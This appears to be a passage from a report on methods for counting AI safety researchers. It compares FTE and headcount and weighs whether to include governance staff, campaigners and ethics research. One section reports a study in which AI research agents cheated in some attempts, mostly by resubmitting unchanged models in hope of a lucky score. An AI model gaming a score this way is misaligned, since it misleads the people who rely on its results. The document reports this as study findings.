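Independent researchers are harder to count because they may have no organisation to report them. The OECD includes volunteers who contribute to an institution's research, so an unpaid researcher who helps a university lab can count towards its total. But someone who works the same hours alone and lives on savings could be left out. Lists of grants can help to find independent researchers who have funding, but not those without it.

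The MATS Residency takes up to 30 people a year and pays them a salary for 6 to 24 months while they pursue their own research agendas, according to cleverhack. An independent researcher who gets a place could appear in a count based on organisations for the first time while continuing the same project.

### Which unit suits which question?

FTE suits questions about capacity, and headcount suits questions about who is in the field. A funder who judged the lab by headcount would think it had more than twice its actual capacity. However, FTE doesn't measure skill, so a new fellow and a professor with 20 years' experience count the same for each hour they work.

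FTE also distorts the make-up of the lab. The fellows are 25% of the lab's people but 14% of its labour, and the engineer is 12.5% of the people but 27% of the labour. A table of nationalities in FTE would count a half-time researcher from Kenya as half a person, so groups whose members mostly work part time would look smaller than they are.

A count in either unit still needs to be broken down by group. The OECD recommends that surveys report employees and outside contributors separately, with a separate total for students among the outside contributors. An AI safety count could list staff, doctoral students, fellows and independent researchers separately, so that readers who think fellows don't belong could subtract them.

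Counting only full-time staff produces a biased picture, although it avoids most of these problems. A company team of eight people who all work on safety full time is equal to the lab by headcount, 2.2 times as large in FTE, and eight times as large by full-time staff. If the lab's grant for the engineer runs out, its full-time count falls to zero, although it still supplies 2.7 FTE. If it is the only such lab in its country, that country drops out of the count.

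Wealthy employers can pay people to work on one subject all year, but universities often need their researchers to teach, and researchers with no local employer in the field have to fit safety work around another job. According to Kairos, the 309 SPAR participants in autumn 2025 were spread across 55 countries, though this doesn't show how much research was done in each. A rule that counts only full-time researchers would exclude any of them who didn't also have a full-time safety job. MATS, which is based mainly in Berkeley and London, sometimes lets fellows work 20 hours a week, but it says that those who need a J-1 visa to enter the United States can work part time only from the UK or remotely.

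### AI agents that do research

All these units measure human work, but AI agents now do some of the research. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues published a test of agents on ten alignment failures, in which a model behaves contrary to its developers' intentions. Examples are deception and sycophancy, where a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief.

For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up. Once a monitoring program had approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the result, and the agents shared their findings and tried again. The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

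share = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 60% to 70% on a test would have closed a quarter of the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five tests, so a method got zero overall if it failed to improve even a single test. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen.

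Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. These participants had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and Chen's team carried out the 30 ideas they submitted, which covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

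The human researchers never saw a result and couldn't revise their ideas, whereas the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so probably owed something to luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. It is still good evidence that agents can cheaply do a kind of work that used to take up researchers' time. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the chips for training, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

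At $4 per agent-hour, human FTE becomes a poor guide to capacity. Suppose two organisations each have 5 FTE of safety researchers, and one of them also spends $1 million a year on agents. That buys 250,000 agent-hours, about 120 times the hours one person works in a year.

Adding 120 to the second one's total would be wrong too, because an hour of an agent's work has no fixed value in human hours. The agents did well on problems with a measurable score. Much alignment research has no such score, and Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated work on it could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. More agent-hours might then produce more false confidence. Even on problems with measurable scores, Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an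 unchanged model in the hope of a lucky score.

People still had to choose the tests, set the rules and decide what counted as cheating. As agents run more of the experiments, human FTE will increasingly measure how much of this supervision a field can supply rather than how much research it can produce. A count meant to show capacity should therefore report both human FTE and spending on agents, as separate figures. A headcount of people in the field can leave agents out.

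## Do governance researchers, campaigners and support staff count?

Non-technical staff make up 500 of the 1,104 full-time equivalents (FTE) in McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, so a count limited to technical work would be 45% smaller. People who argue about whether to count these staff often confuse whether governance is part of AI safety with whether a particular governance job is research.

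| | Research | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| **Technical AI safety** | Devises a test for deception in language models | Runs the office of the lab that devised the test |
| **AI governance** | Studies whether a licensing law would make companies use the test | Campaigns for the law |

A technical-only count should cover the top row, and a research-only count should cover the left-hand column. Published lists rarely stick to either definition. McAleese's technical list includes MATS (20 FTE), which trains researchers, and Constellation (18) and the London Initiative for AI Safety (10), which provide workspace and run programmes. McAleese doesn't say how many of these 48 FTE do research themselves.

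The non-technical list has the opposite problem, because it includes a lot of research. McAleese puts each organisation as a whole into one category. The published table has 161 FTE under research, 223 under governance, 79 under advocacy and 26 under other headings. These add up to 489 FTE, which doesn't match McAleese's current total because McAleese revised the total but not the table. The 223 includes 40 FTE at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, and 50 at the European AI Office, most of whom are probably officials with other duties. Depending on how many of the governance and forecasting staff do research, the list could contain about 160 to 400 FTE non-technical researchers.

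### The arguments for a narrow and a broad count

The people in a technical-only count have broadly similar skills, so the total can help a lab or training programme judge how hard it will be to hire. A combined total is less useful for this because a surplus of machine learning engineers won't fill governance jobs that require a law degree, a security clearance or a particular citizenship.

Technical work also tends to leave clearer evidence. A researcher who finds a way to detect deception can publish the method and the test results, and other people can try it. A policy researcher may write a private memo to an official, and even if the law later changes, it's hard to tell whether the memo contributed.

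ETO takes a narrow approach for a different reason. It considers public-policy research less likely to count as AI safety research, even when it discusses safety, because such research is mostly about changing AI developers' incentives rather than directly about how to build AI systems safely. Some research on governance interventions still qualifies.

The main argument for a broad count is that whether anyone uses the safety methods technical researchers invent depends on policy. A reliable test for dangerous capabilities achieves little if companies can skip it. A technical-only count would therefore mislead a funder who wants to know how many people are trying to reduce the risks from AI.

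This is a good reason to include governance in the field, but it doesn't make everyone in governance a researcher. Health officials decide whether doctors may prescribe a new drug, but they aren't counted as pharmacologists. Someone who accepts the argument for a broad count can still report governance researchers, campaigners and support staff on separate lines.

### How much governance do existing counts include?

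The share of governance work in a count depends heavily on which publications it covers. A classifier that sorted papers from three large machine learning conferences put only 26 of 2,328 safety papers under policy and governance. Governance researchers mostly publish in law reviews, policy journals and reports from their own institutes.

Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, explained what 80,000 Hours counted in its estimate of 400 full-time equivalents (FTE). The estimate includes governance research and advocacy, but only the time people spend on risks that could threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. It excludes people still training for such work and people whose work might reduce the risk indirectly, for example by making war between great powers less likely.

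Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) were more permissive in *Studying People to Study AI*, a survey of 93 AI safety and ethics researchers about research with human participants. Anyone who considered their own work relevant could take part, and the team deliberately allowed for governance practitioners who may not publish.

| Count | Unit | Governance share |
|---|---|---|
| Conference papers, 2019–2026 | Safety papers | 26 of 2,328 (1%) |
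| Hilton, for 2022 | FTE | 107 of 419 (26%) |
| Bo and colleagues, 2026 | People | 25 of 93 (27%) |
| *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | FTE | 500 of 1,104 (45%) |

The survey was open to practitioners who do not publish, but its recruitment probably under-represented them. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly from people who had attended a conference on safe and ethical AI, and contacted only those with a minimum level of research engagement, such as one published paper or a senior post at a relevant organisation. A junior policy adviser with no publications was therefore eligible but unlikely to be invited. The team also posted on social media and searched for people who had written influential papers. Of the respondents, 71% worked in academia.

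### Campaigners

McAleese's advocacy category includes 20 FTE at PauseAI, 18 at The Future Society and 10 at ControlAI. Persuading a minister to act on existing knowledge isn't research in the OECD's sense, even though staff at these organisations may read a lot of research and summarise it for politicians.

Some organisations move between the technical and non-technical lists. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is on the technical list with 10 FTE until 2024, and on the non-technical list from 2024 with 5 FTE of advocacy. This appears as a loss of 10 FTE in a technical-only count and a loss of 5 in a count that includes both.

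Counting advocates separately can also help the people who think they matter most. An American policy advocate used websites and LinkedIn to count AI governance staff in the United States, and found 202.5 full-time-equivalent researchers and 55.75 full-time-equivalent advocates. The advocate wanted to show that the field produces more ideas than its advocates can take to politicians. That argument depends on the ratio of about 3.6 researchers to each advocate, which a single total of 258 would have hidden.

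The advocate sorted people mainly by job title, counting a "fellow" or "policy analyst" as a researcher and a "government relations associate" as an advocate, though many people do some of both. The advocate considered what would happen if researchers spent 10% of their time on advocacy. That would move about 20 FTE from research to advocacy and lower the ratio to 2.4 to one. The advocate got nearly three to one by assuming that part-time advocacy is half as effective per hour. That may be true, but FTE measures time, not results, so a count of labour shouldn't include the discount.

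The same count left out professors with no link to a policy institute or advocacy group, on the assumption that they mostly teach or do purely academic work. It would exclude a law professor without such a link who writes about liability for AI accidents, although that is governance research by any ordinary definition.

### Two disputes over the numbers

When McAleese published the first version of the 2022 count, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that its figure of 93 non-technical researchers should be about 55. The commenter lowered the figures for eight organisations, which brought the total to roughly 42, then added 8 people at the think tank Rethink Priorities and perhaps 5 at the funder Open Philanthropy.

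| Organisation | First estimate | Commenter's view | McAleese's revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 10 | A few; not focused on AI safety | 10 |
| Stanford Existential Risks Initiative | 10 | No full-time non-technical researchers | Removed |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | 5 | No full-time non-technical researchers | Removed |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 10 | A few at most, together with the row below | 4 |
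| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 5 | See the row above | 3 |
| Future of Life Institute | 5 | A few at most; more policy and field-building than research | 4 |
| Epoch AI | 10 | About 3 | 4 |
| GoodAI | 10 | A few at most; no mention of policy in its research plans | Moved to the technical list |

The two existential risk initiatives lost their places because they had no full-time researchers of the right kind, while the disagreement over CSET was about what its researchers study. McAleese kept the estimate at 10 because CSET seemed to have a core group of about five researchers and 20 to 30 others, and had released more than 20 publications that year, about half of them on AI governance. The commenter replied that, according to a good source, well under 10 people there focused on safety. Both could have been right, since a paper on how AI affects competition between countries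 is about AI governance but may have little to do with safety.

The combined count for the rows in the table fell from 65 to 25, reflecting a large disagreement about who belonged. The final non-technical total was 86, only seven below the first version, because McAleese had also added other rows, including 5 people at Open Philanthropy and 10 researchers at unlisted organisations.

The Leverhulme researcher made a similar objection, and thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's 25 FTE belonged on the 2025 list. The centre covers a broad mix of governance, ethics and humanities research. That quarter included a group that mainly does technical testing and uses the results to advise policymakers, so even these staff don't fit neatly on a non-technical list. The researcher expected the same problem at other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute (15 FTE).

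McAleese replied that some of the guesses behind the list might be too high and that the Leverhulme figure could be lowered, but the published table still lists it as 25.

A quarter of 25 is about 6 FTE. Applying the correction to both institutes would remove 30 FTE, or 6% of the non-technical table. The correction has a larger effect on estimates of growth. In 2022, McAleese found 21 research fellows and senior research fellows at the Leverhulme Centre, many with posts elsewhere, and deliberately chose a low estimate of 4. The 2025 estimate was 25, about six times as high. If only a quarter of the 2025 staff belong in the count, the relevant group grew from about 4 to about 6.

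### Technical governance, forecasting, standards and law

Some governance work is technical, such as developing a way to check where a computer chip is so that a government can enforce limits on who may use it. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) define technical AI governance as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. They classify it as AI governance rather than AI safety because it doesn't aim to make AI systems safer directly. ETO draws a similar line.

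The line between technical governance and technical safety is hard to apply to individual projects. Reuel and colleagues list evaluating models reliably, detecting attacks on them and making them resist harmful modification among the open problems in technical governance, but technical safety researchers work on all of these too. Measures that directly make a system safer count as technical governance only when they support governance, so the same experiment can count as either, depending on its purpose.

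Three evaluation groups on McAleese's technical list, METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, together have 100 FTE, or 17% of the technical total. If a group tests whether a model can help someone build a weapon, the model's developers may use the result to decide what to fix, and a government may use it to decide whether to intervene. The American advocate described Apollo's 20 research staff as governance researchers, while McAleese lists 19 FTE there as technical. Adding McAleese's technical count to the advocate's governance count could therefore include Apollo twice.

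It seems better to classify people who do technical work for governance by what they do than by who uses the results. Someone who designs and runs experiments on models has the skills that a technical-only count is meant to measure. A count could list these people under both technical and governance research, as long as it includes them only once in the total.

Forecasters are even harder to place. Their work is plainly research, so the disagreement is only about whether its subject counts. McAleese lists 5 FTE at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, as technical and 20 as non-technical. The advocate left out all 22 of Epoch's staff because most of its research predicts what AI will be able to do and doesn't analyse how to govern it. Reuel and colleagues, by contrast, treat predicting future developments as part of technical governance. McAleese lists the AI Futures Project, another group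 known for its forecasts, under advocacy.

The subject of standards work is clearer, but the jobs vary. Reuel and colleagues treat translating policy goals into technical requirements as an open research problem. If a regulation requires models to be "robust", somebody has to work out what to measure and what score is good enough. That person is doing research, while a colleague who schedules the standards committee's meetings is not.

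*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) is a paper on the international AI summits whose contributors include a lawyer who specialises in AI compliance, a GovAI research scholar with a background in diplomacy and a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind who works on long-term strategy and governance. A research-only count should include the lawyer's hours on the paper but not any hours spent advising clients. A technical-only count would leave out the Google DeepMind scientist's governance work, though a count by employer and job title would probably include it.

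### Grantmakers, support staff and engineers

Estimates of the number of AI safety grantmakers depend on which of the staff around them are counted. In March 2026, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, roughly estimated that 30 to 60 FTE worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs raised the estimate to 70 to 90. The figures in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated in November, add up to about 140 FTE at 13 funders.

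McAleese's 2025 list counted 15 full-time equivalents under research at Open Philanthropy, which is now called Coefficient Giving. Manifund counted 75. Coefficient Giving has 43 people on AI-focused grant teams, and Manifund added a share of the operations, communications and partnerships staff who work across all of the organisation's subjects. Some of the difference between the two counts may be due to recent hiring, but much of it comes from including support staff.

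Grantmakers can influence research a great deal by suggesting a project, finding someone to lead it and asking for changes to the plan. They are part of the field's workforce, but choosing which research to fund isn't the same as doing it. A grantmaker who spends a fifth of the year on a research report adds 0.2 FTE to a count of researchers.

Field-builders run courses, fellowships and events. A programme manager may help 100 people begin research without doing any themselves. A count that includes both the manager and the fellows measures the field's workforce rather than its number of researchers.

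There are at least three defensible ways to count operations staff. Suppose a think tank has six researchers, two campaigners and four people who handle its accounts, hiring and events. Counting only the researchers gives 6. Dividing the support staff proportionally between research and campaigning, as the American advocate did, assigns three of the four to research and gives 9. Counting everyone gives 12. The second figure is useful for estimating what research costs, but readers could easily mistake it for nine researchers.

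Across the whole field, support staff could outnumber the people they support. 80,000 Hours estimated that about 800 people worked in supporting roles in 2022, based on Hilton's comparison of staff and researcher numbers at organisations in the AI Watch database. But the 90% range ran from 2 to 2,357, so the estimate is almost uninformative. McAleese's 2025 list already includes some support staff, so adding a similar allowance to its total would count some of them twice.

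Hilton included engineers who seemed to work directly on technical safety, but not machine learning engineers who build systems mainly for other purposes, though safety researchers might use them. For example, an engineer who writes software to inspect a model's internal workings would count, but one who helps to train a general-purpose chatbot would not, even if safety researchers later run experiments on it.

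If CSET's definition of an AI development job were adapted to safety, it would probably include the engineer who writes the inspection software and exclude the lab's accountant. It wouldn't settle whether the OECD would class the engineer as a researcher or a technician, because that depends on who directs the work. If four engineers on a ten-person safety team only carry out other people's designs, the team has ten technical staff, of whom six are researchers.

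### Has AI governance grown, or just its name?

The number of Google Scholar profiles with the label "AI governance" rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025, which McAleese took as evidence that the field had grown. But users choose their own labels, so some of the increase may come from established researchers who only changed their profiles.

Some of the growth is certainly real. About 190 of the 489 FTE in McAleese's non-technical table are at organisations founded in 2023 or later. However, PauseAI, ControlAI and three government bodies account for 115 of those 190, and campaigners and officials have less reason than academics to keep a Google Scholar profile. New organisations can therefore explain only part of the increase in profiles.

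The name "AI governance" also seems to have spread to other kinds of work. The IAPP, a professional body for data privacy workers, expanded its mission to include AI governance around autumn 2024. A privacy specialist who now checks a company's AI products may reasonably adopt the label without doing any safety research. *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for an analysis of 1,178 papers on AI risk and reliability, a subject that would fall under technical research in many counts.

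Even a moderate amount of relabelling would greatly reduce the apparent growth rate of almost 90% a year. If a quarter of the 255 additional people had already worked on AI governance in 2022 under another name, the true starting number was about 109 and growth was 40% a year. If half of them had, growth was 20% a year. The label count is therefore evidence that the field grew, but only weak evidence of how fast.

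In 2022 McAleese looked through the 45 profiles and found about eight people who didn't work at an organisation already on the list. Someone could take a random sample of 50 of today's profiles and look up when each person first published on AI policy. That would estimate the share already in the field by 2022 to within about 14 percentage points.

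## Does research on AI ethics, fairness and reliability count?

Two published counts of AI safety papers give totals of about 45,000 and 2,328. ETO's researchers reached the larger figure by applying a broad definition to English-language articles from 2018 to 2023. The smaller figure comes from a 2026 tracker of three machine learning conferences. Its makers kept fairness and reliability separate from safety. When someone builds a list of researchers from a list of papers, the definition used to select the papers also determines which authors count.

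### Two definitions of a safety paper

ETO uses a broad test, which is whether an article is mainly about getting AI systems to do their job without much harm. This includes work on robustness (whether a system still works when its input is noisy, unfamiliar or malicious), explainability, unwanted bias, alignment with human values, and the monitoring and testing of deployed systems. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* lists algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning (the corruption of a system's training data) among the notable clusters.

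ETO's definition still leaves out much of AI ethics, including philosophical arguments about what fairness means, most research on privacy in machine learning, and studies of how companies produce their training data, unless the data directly affect how a system behaves. A method for making an AI system follow utilitarian values would probably count, but an article on why AI developers should prefer utilitarian ethics to an ethics of duty probably wouldn't.

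ETO also leaves out some work on catastrophic risk, because it excludes research agendas and studies of indirect effects, such as whether widespread AI might eventually destabilise some kinds of government. Both kinds of work are common among people who worry about AI catastrophes.

For the conference tracker, a language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. It sorted the papers into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The safety class is for research on the most advanced models and on alignment failures. Each paper gets only one class, so a paper that is mainly about fairness can't also count as safety.

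The two definitions would probably sort these imaginary papers as follows.

| Subject of the paper | ETO | Conference tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a language model deceives its users | Safety | Safety |
| Racial bias in a program that screens job applicants | Safety | Ethics and fairness |
| How to keep an image classifier accurate when photos are blurred | Safety | Reliability |
| Which definition of fairness is morally best | Not safety | Ethics and fairness |
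| A faster way to train any neural network | Not safety | General capabilities |

ETO's staff couldn't read every AI article, so they trained a classifier. CSET analysts labelled a sample by hand and refined the definition over several rounds. The team then wrote simple rules that used keywords and details such as publication year to predict whether an article was about safety, and kept the rules that were right at least 74% of the time. They used these rules to give a larger set of articles rough labels, then trained the classifier on that set.

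According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, the 45,000 articles that the classifier labeled as safety research make up about 2% of AI research, which implies that it sorted more than 2 million. If it wrongly accepted 0.5% of the articles that weren't about safety, about 11,000 of the 45,000, or a quarter, would be false positives. ETO acknowledges that the classifier produces some false positives.

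### How much of the gap comes from the definition?

ETO's total is 19 times the tracker's, but the gap is much larger when both are compared over the same years. Of the tracker's 2,328 papers, 91% appeared in 2024 or later, after ETO's period had ended, and only 215 appeared in 2019–2023. ETO's annual number roughly quadrupled between 2018 and 2023. If it grew at a steady rate, ETO has about 42,000 articles for 2019–2023, nearly 200 times as many as the tracker. The country figures in ETO's *AI safety* page, which has more recent data, imply a total of about 56,000 for 2019–2024.

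Most of the gap comes from the choice of venues. The three conferences accepted 22,661 papers on all subjects in 2019–2023, so even counting them all as safety papers would give little more than half of ETO's total.

Measuring the effect of the definition itself requires applying two definitions to the same papers, which two other studies make possible. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove irrelevant results, which left 6,442 papers. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026), writing with Serena Oduro, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences over the same years.

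Roytburg and Miller count robustness and explainability as part of safety. Silva deliberately chose a narrower definition, based on the safety policies of the companies that develop the most capable models, and put general reliability in a separate class.

Silva matched 4,317 papers across the two collections. Roytburg and Miller had classed 2,226 of these as safety, a category in which they included explainability. In an initial screening, Silva classed 26% of those 2,226 as safety, 33% as reliability, 30% as general machine learning and 11% as ethics.

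At the same conferences, the narrower definition shrinks the safety literature by a factor of about four, or about six if the broader count also includes ethics. The true difference may be smaller, because this comparison ignores any safety papers that Roytburg and Miller's search missed. If ETO's definition is about as broad as Roytburg and Miller's, definitions account for a factor of four to six in the gap, and venues account for the remaining factor of roughly 30 to 50.

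The definition also changes how fast the field seems to grow, as Silva's figures show.

| Papers counted | 2020 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 34 | 1,282 | 38-fold |
| Ethics | 318 | 1,213 | 3.8-fold |
| Both | 352 | 2,495 | 7.1-fold |
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9-fold |

Ethics made up 90% of the combined total in 2020 and 49% in 2025. Including it would therefore have hidden most of the growth in safety research, while excluding it would have left out nearly all of the earlier work.

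The tracker shows a similar rise, from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 1.5% in 2023 and 8.3% in 2026. Its 2025 figure of 6.1% is close to Silva's 6.4%. But both projects used DeepSeek models and nearly identical classes, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they drew the boundary in the right place.

ETO's 2% is a share of all AI research up to 2023. Over 2019–2023, the tracker's share was just under 1%, so its 8.3% figure is not evidence of a broader definition than ETO's.

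### Most safety papers have no link to a safety organisation

The tracker's makers also searched the full text of the safety papers for connections to a list of AI safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A connection could be an author's affiliation or a mention in the acknowledgements. Of the 954 papers from 2026 that they could retrieve, 150 (16%) had a connection, compared with five out of nine in 2019.

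The makers estimate that their search missed about 10% of affiliations. Correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%, though organisations missing from their list could raise it further. Even so, under a fairly narrow definition of safety, most safety papers at these conferences seem to come from people with no tie to the kind of organisation on McAleese's list.

These people don't necessarily do most of the work. An author with one safety paper may spend the rest of the year on something else, while an employee of a safety organisation may work on safety full time without publishing at a conference.

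### Reliability, and topics that change sides

Reliability has been treated as part of AI safety before. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* covered robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns what its objective should be as well as how to meet it.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, surveyed peer-reviewed papers to see what safety researchers study. In November 2023 they searched two academic databases for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed references from 11 influential papers. They narrowed almost 2,800 results down to 383. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, for example how to keep a classifier accurate when some of its training examples have the wrong labels. The smallest group dealt with undesirable behaviour by AI systems, and only some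 of those discussed existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude from a literature review that AI safety continues the work of engineers who made aircraft and other technologies safer. Their search terms partly produced this result, since a search for "robust" will find papers on robustness. The review also left out online forums and most preprints, where a lot of research on catastrophic risk appears. It shows that many people publish work on safe AI without reference to extinction, but not what share of the field they are.

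The line between reliability and safety can also depend on the kind of model. Under Silva's rules, defending an image classifier against malicious input is reliability research, but defending a language model against it is safety research. A specialist who switched from images to language models would start to count as a safety researcher without learning a new subject.

A topic can also stop counting as safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. *A genealogy of AI safety* estimates that preprints on RLHF rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, and explains that RLHF had stopped being a safety topic and become standard practice. Adding those 1,777 papers to the 744 that the tracker found for 2025 would more than triple that year's total, though some papers would appear in both counts. To measure growth, a count has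 to apply the same topic rules to every year.

### Are ethics and safety one field?

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that tying AI safety to existential risk may exclude researchers who want AI to be safe but approach the problem differently. It may also turn people who doubt the risk of extinction against safety measures in general.

Silva makes the more political argument that the boundary of AI safety determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts only as bias. Company safety policies, for example, typically set thresholds for help with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but most have none for racial discrimination. Silva names NVIDIA and Cohere as partial exceptions.

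Of Silva's 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race in the abstract and none named Black communities. Silva classed another 4,226 papers as ethics. Across the two classes, 254 papers focused on race, and all but two were in the ethics class. A count based on Silva's safety class would therefore omit nearly everyone whose papers focus on racial harm.

This result is partly circular, because Silva's rules classify papers on social bias in language models as ethics unless they treat bias mainly as a safety problem. Silva acknowledges this and offers three measures meant to avoid it. One of them, how often safety papers mention race, still depends on which papers are classified as safety.

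The other two measures are better. Three ethics conferences published 55% of the race-focused papers but only 2.5% of all the papers. Only three of the 254 abstracts described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety, though the model that judged the vocabulary had been told each paper's class, which may have influenced its judgments.

A few of the papers have a stronger case for being included. They found that toxicity filters and training meant to make language models less toxic or better aligned can harm speakers of African American English. Testing whether a safety method has harmful side effects is safety research by almost any definition, but these papers were framed and classed as ethics.

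#### Do the two groups work together?

Roytburg and Miller looked at co-authorship among the 4,564 people with at least two papers in their collection. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. The rate was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers.

But 51% of these authors had a mixed record, with both safety and ethics terms in their papers. The three published rates fit together exactly if there are only two groups, so the calculation seems either to leave out the mixed authors or to assign each of them to one side. The 83.1% is therefore a poor measure of how isolated the two groups are, since it doesn't separate out the people most likely to connect them. However, a single ethics term can be enough to make a safety researcher "mixed", so the 51% probably overstates how many people work on both.

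The divide looks smaller when compared with chance. Roytburg and Miller found that 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher were connected by a chain of five or fewer collaborations, versus 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined whether AI ethics and AI safety papers discuss each other's field. They collected all 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018, and 1,780 safety papers from their earlier review and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model was able to score 3,536 of these papers from 1 to 4 on engagement (how far a paper discusses the other field's positions) and integration (how far it combines ideas from both). Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high.

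| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Low engagement** | Disengagement: 3,373 | Compartmentalised coexistence: 72 |
| **High engagement** | Radical confrontation: 32 | Critical bridging: 59 |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but the scores can't show whether an omission was deliberate. A paper about how a language model works internally may have no reason to mention police use of facial recognition. The 95.4% of papers classed as disengaged may show little more than how specialised the research is. Open hostility was rare, with 1.5% of ethics papers and 0.3% of safety papers confronting the other field.

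The same study found that both fields work on explaining models' decisions, improving flawed benchmarks and teaching AI systems human values. Work on how people can challenge automated decisions came mostly from ethics researchers, and work on collusion between AI agents came mostly from safety researchers. The fields overlap enough to justify a combined total, but a researcher from one often couldn't replace a researcher from the other.

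### The case for a narrow count

People who favour a narrow count usually want to know how many researchers are trying to prevent a catastrophe. The compilers of the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* chose papers according to the motivation behind them. TAI stands for transformative AI, which would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. One compiler commented that papers by the researcher Hendrycks were borderline and that they would now leave out one of those papers. The compiler thought highly of the work but believed it would have happened even if nobody had been worried about transformative AI.

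This test suits a funder who wants to know what concern about catastrophe has added to ordinary research. But it requires guessing at motives, which authors don't always state in their papers. It also leaves out useful work done for other reasons, even though a good defence against misuse works equally well whatever its inventor's motive.

Even a list restricted to AI safety may be too broad for such a funder. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers. Its author started with about 350 and added papers that cited at least three of them, if an AI model was confident that the new papers were about safety. The author thinks, without having measured it, that most of the papers do little to reduce the risk of catastrophe, because academics get jobs by publishing novel papers that other academics cite.

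Silva reports that only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers (1.3%) were mainly about dangerous-capability tests, biological risks, control (limiting the harm an untrustworthy model can do), or models that scheme or deceive. The conference tracker has 101 under the same headings, or 4.3% of its safety papers.

The field's research on catastrophic risk surely includes more than the 28 papers Silva describes that way. Many people who study how models work internally, or how to train them to follow instructions, do so because they fear a catastrophe. Neither count includes company reports or preprints, where researchers also publish work on these subjects.

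Some of the disagreement is about priorities. Roytburg and Miller describe a "distraction argument" that concern about speculative disasters takes money and talent away from people whom AI already harms. They also describe a "scoping argument" that ethicists' calls for justice are often too vague for engineers to act on. Neither argument determines how many people do each kind of work. Anyone who thinks that extinction gets too much or too little attention needs separate totals for the two kinds of work to show it.

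### From papers to people

Roytburg and Miller's data show how much these choices affect a headcount.

| Authors counted | At least one paper | At least two papers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 9,634 | 1,233 |
| Safety only or mixed | 13,426 | 3,561 |
| Safety, mixed or ethics | 20,690 | 4,564 |

Including ethics roughly doubles the number of authors with at least one paper, from 9,634 to 20,690. Requiring a second paper has a larger effect, because 78% of the authors have only one. People who write more papers are more likely to use an ethics term in at least one of them, so counting only "safety only" authors tends to remove the most productive people. "Safety only or mixed" is therefore probably the better basis for a count of safety researchers.

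Silva's narrower definition would reduce these numbers further. If the number of authors fell in proportion to the number of papers, the 9,634 would become about 2,500. These figures cover everyone who published over six years, including people who have since moved to other subjects, and they don't measure how much time anyone spent on safety.

### Asking researchers whether they belong

Researchers could decide for themselves whether they count, instead of having their papers sorted. Bo and colleagues took this approach, partly to include people who might feel excluded by narrower definitions of AI safety. They asked about "AI safety and ethics" and let respondents choose more than one research area. Besides the 25 respondents whose main area was governance, 32 chose technical work, 26 sociotechnical work (how AI affects people and society) and 10 normative work, such as moral philosophy.

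Of the 93 people, 77 identified with more than one area, although recruitment through a joint safety and ethics conference probably makes this overlap look more common than it is. A system that allows only one class per paper can easily miss it.

Counting people by self-identification can also include researchers who disguise what they work on in their publications. One doctoral student told Bo and colleagues that their adviser cared only about better benchmark scores. The student planned to fit the subjects they thought important into a thesis that looked like ordinary AI research. A classifier that used only the abstracts might label that work as general capabilities research.

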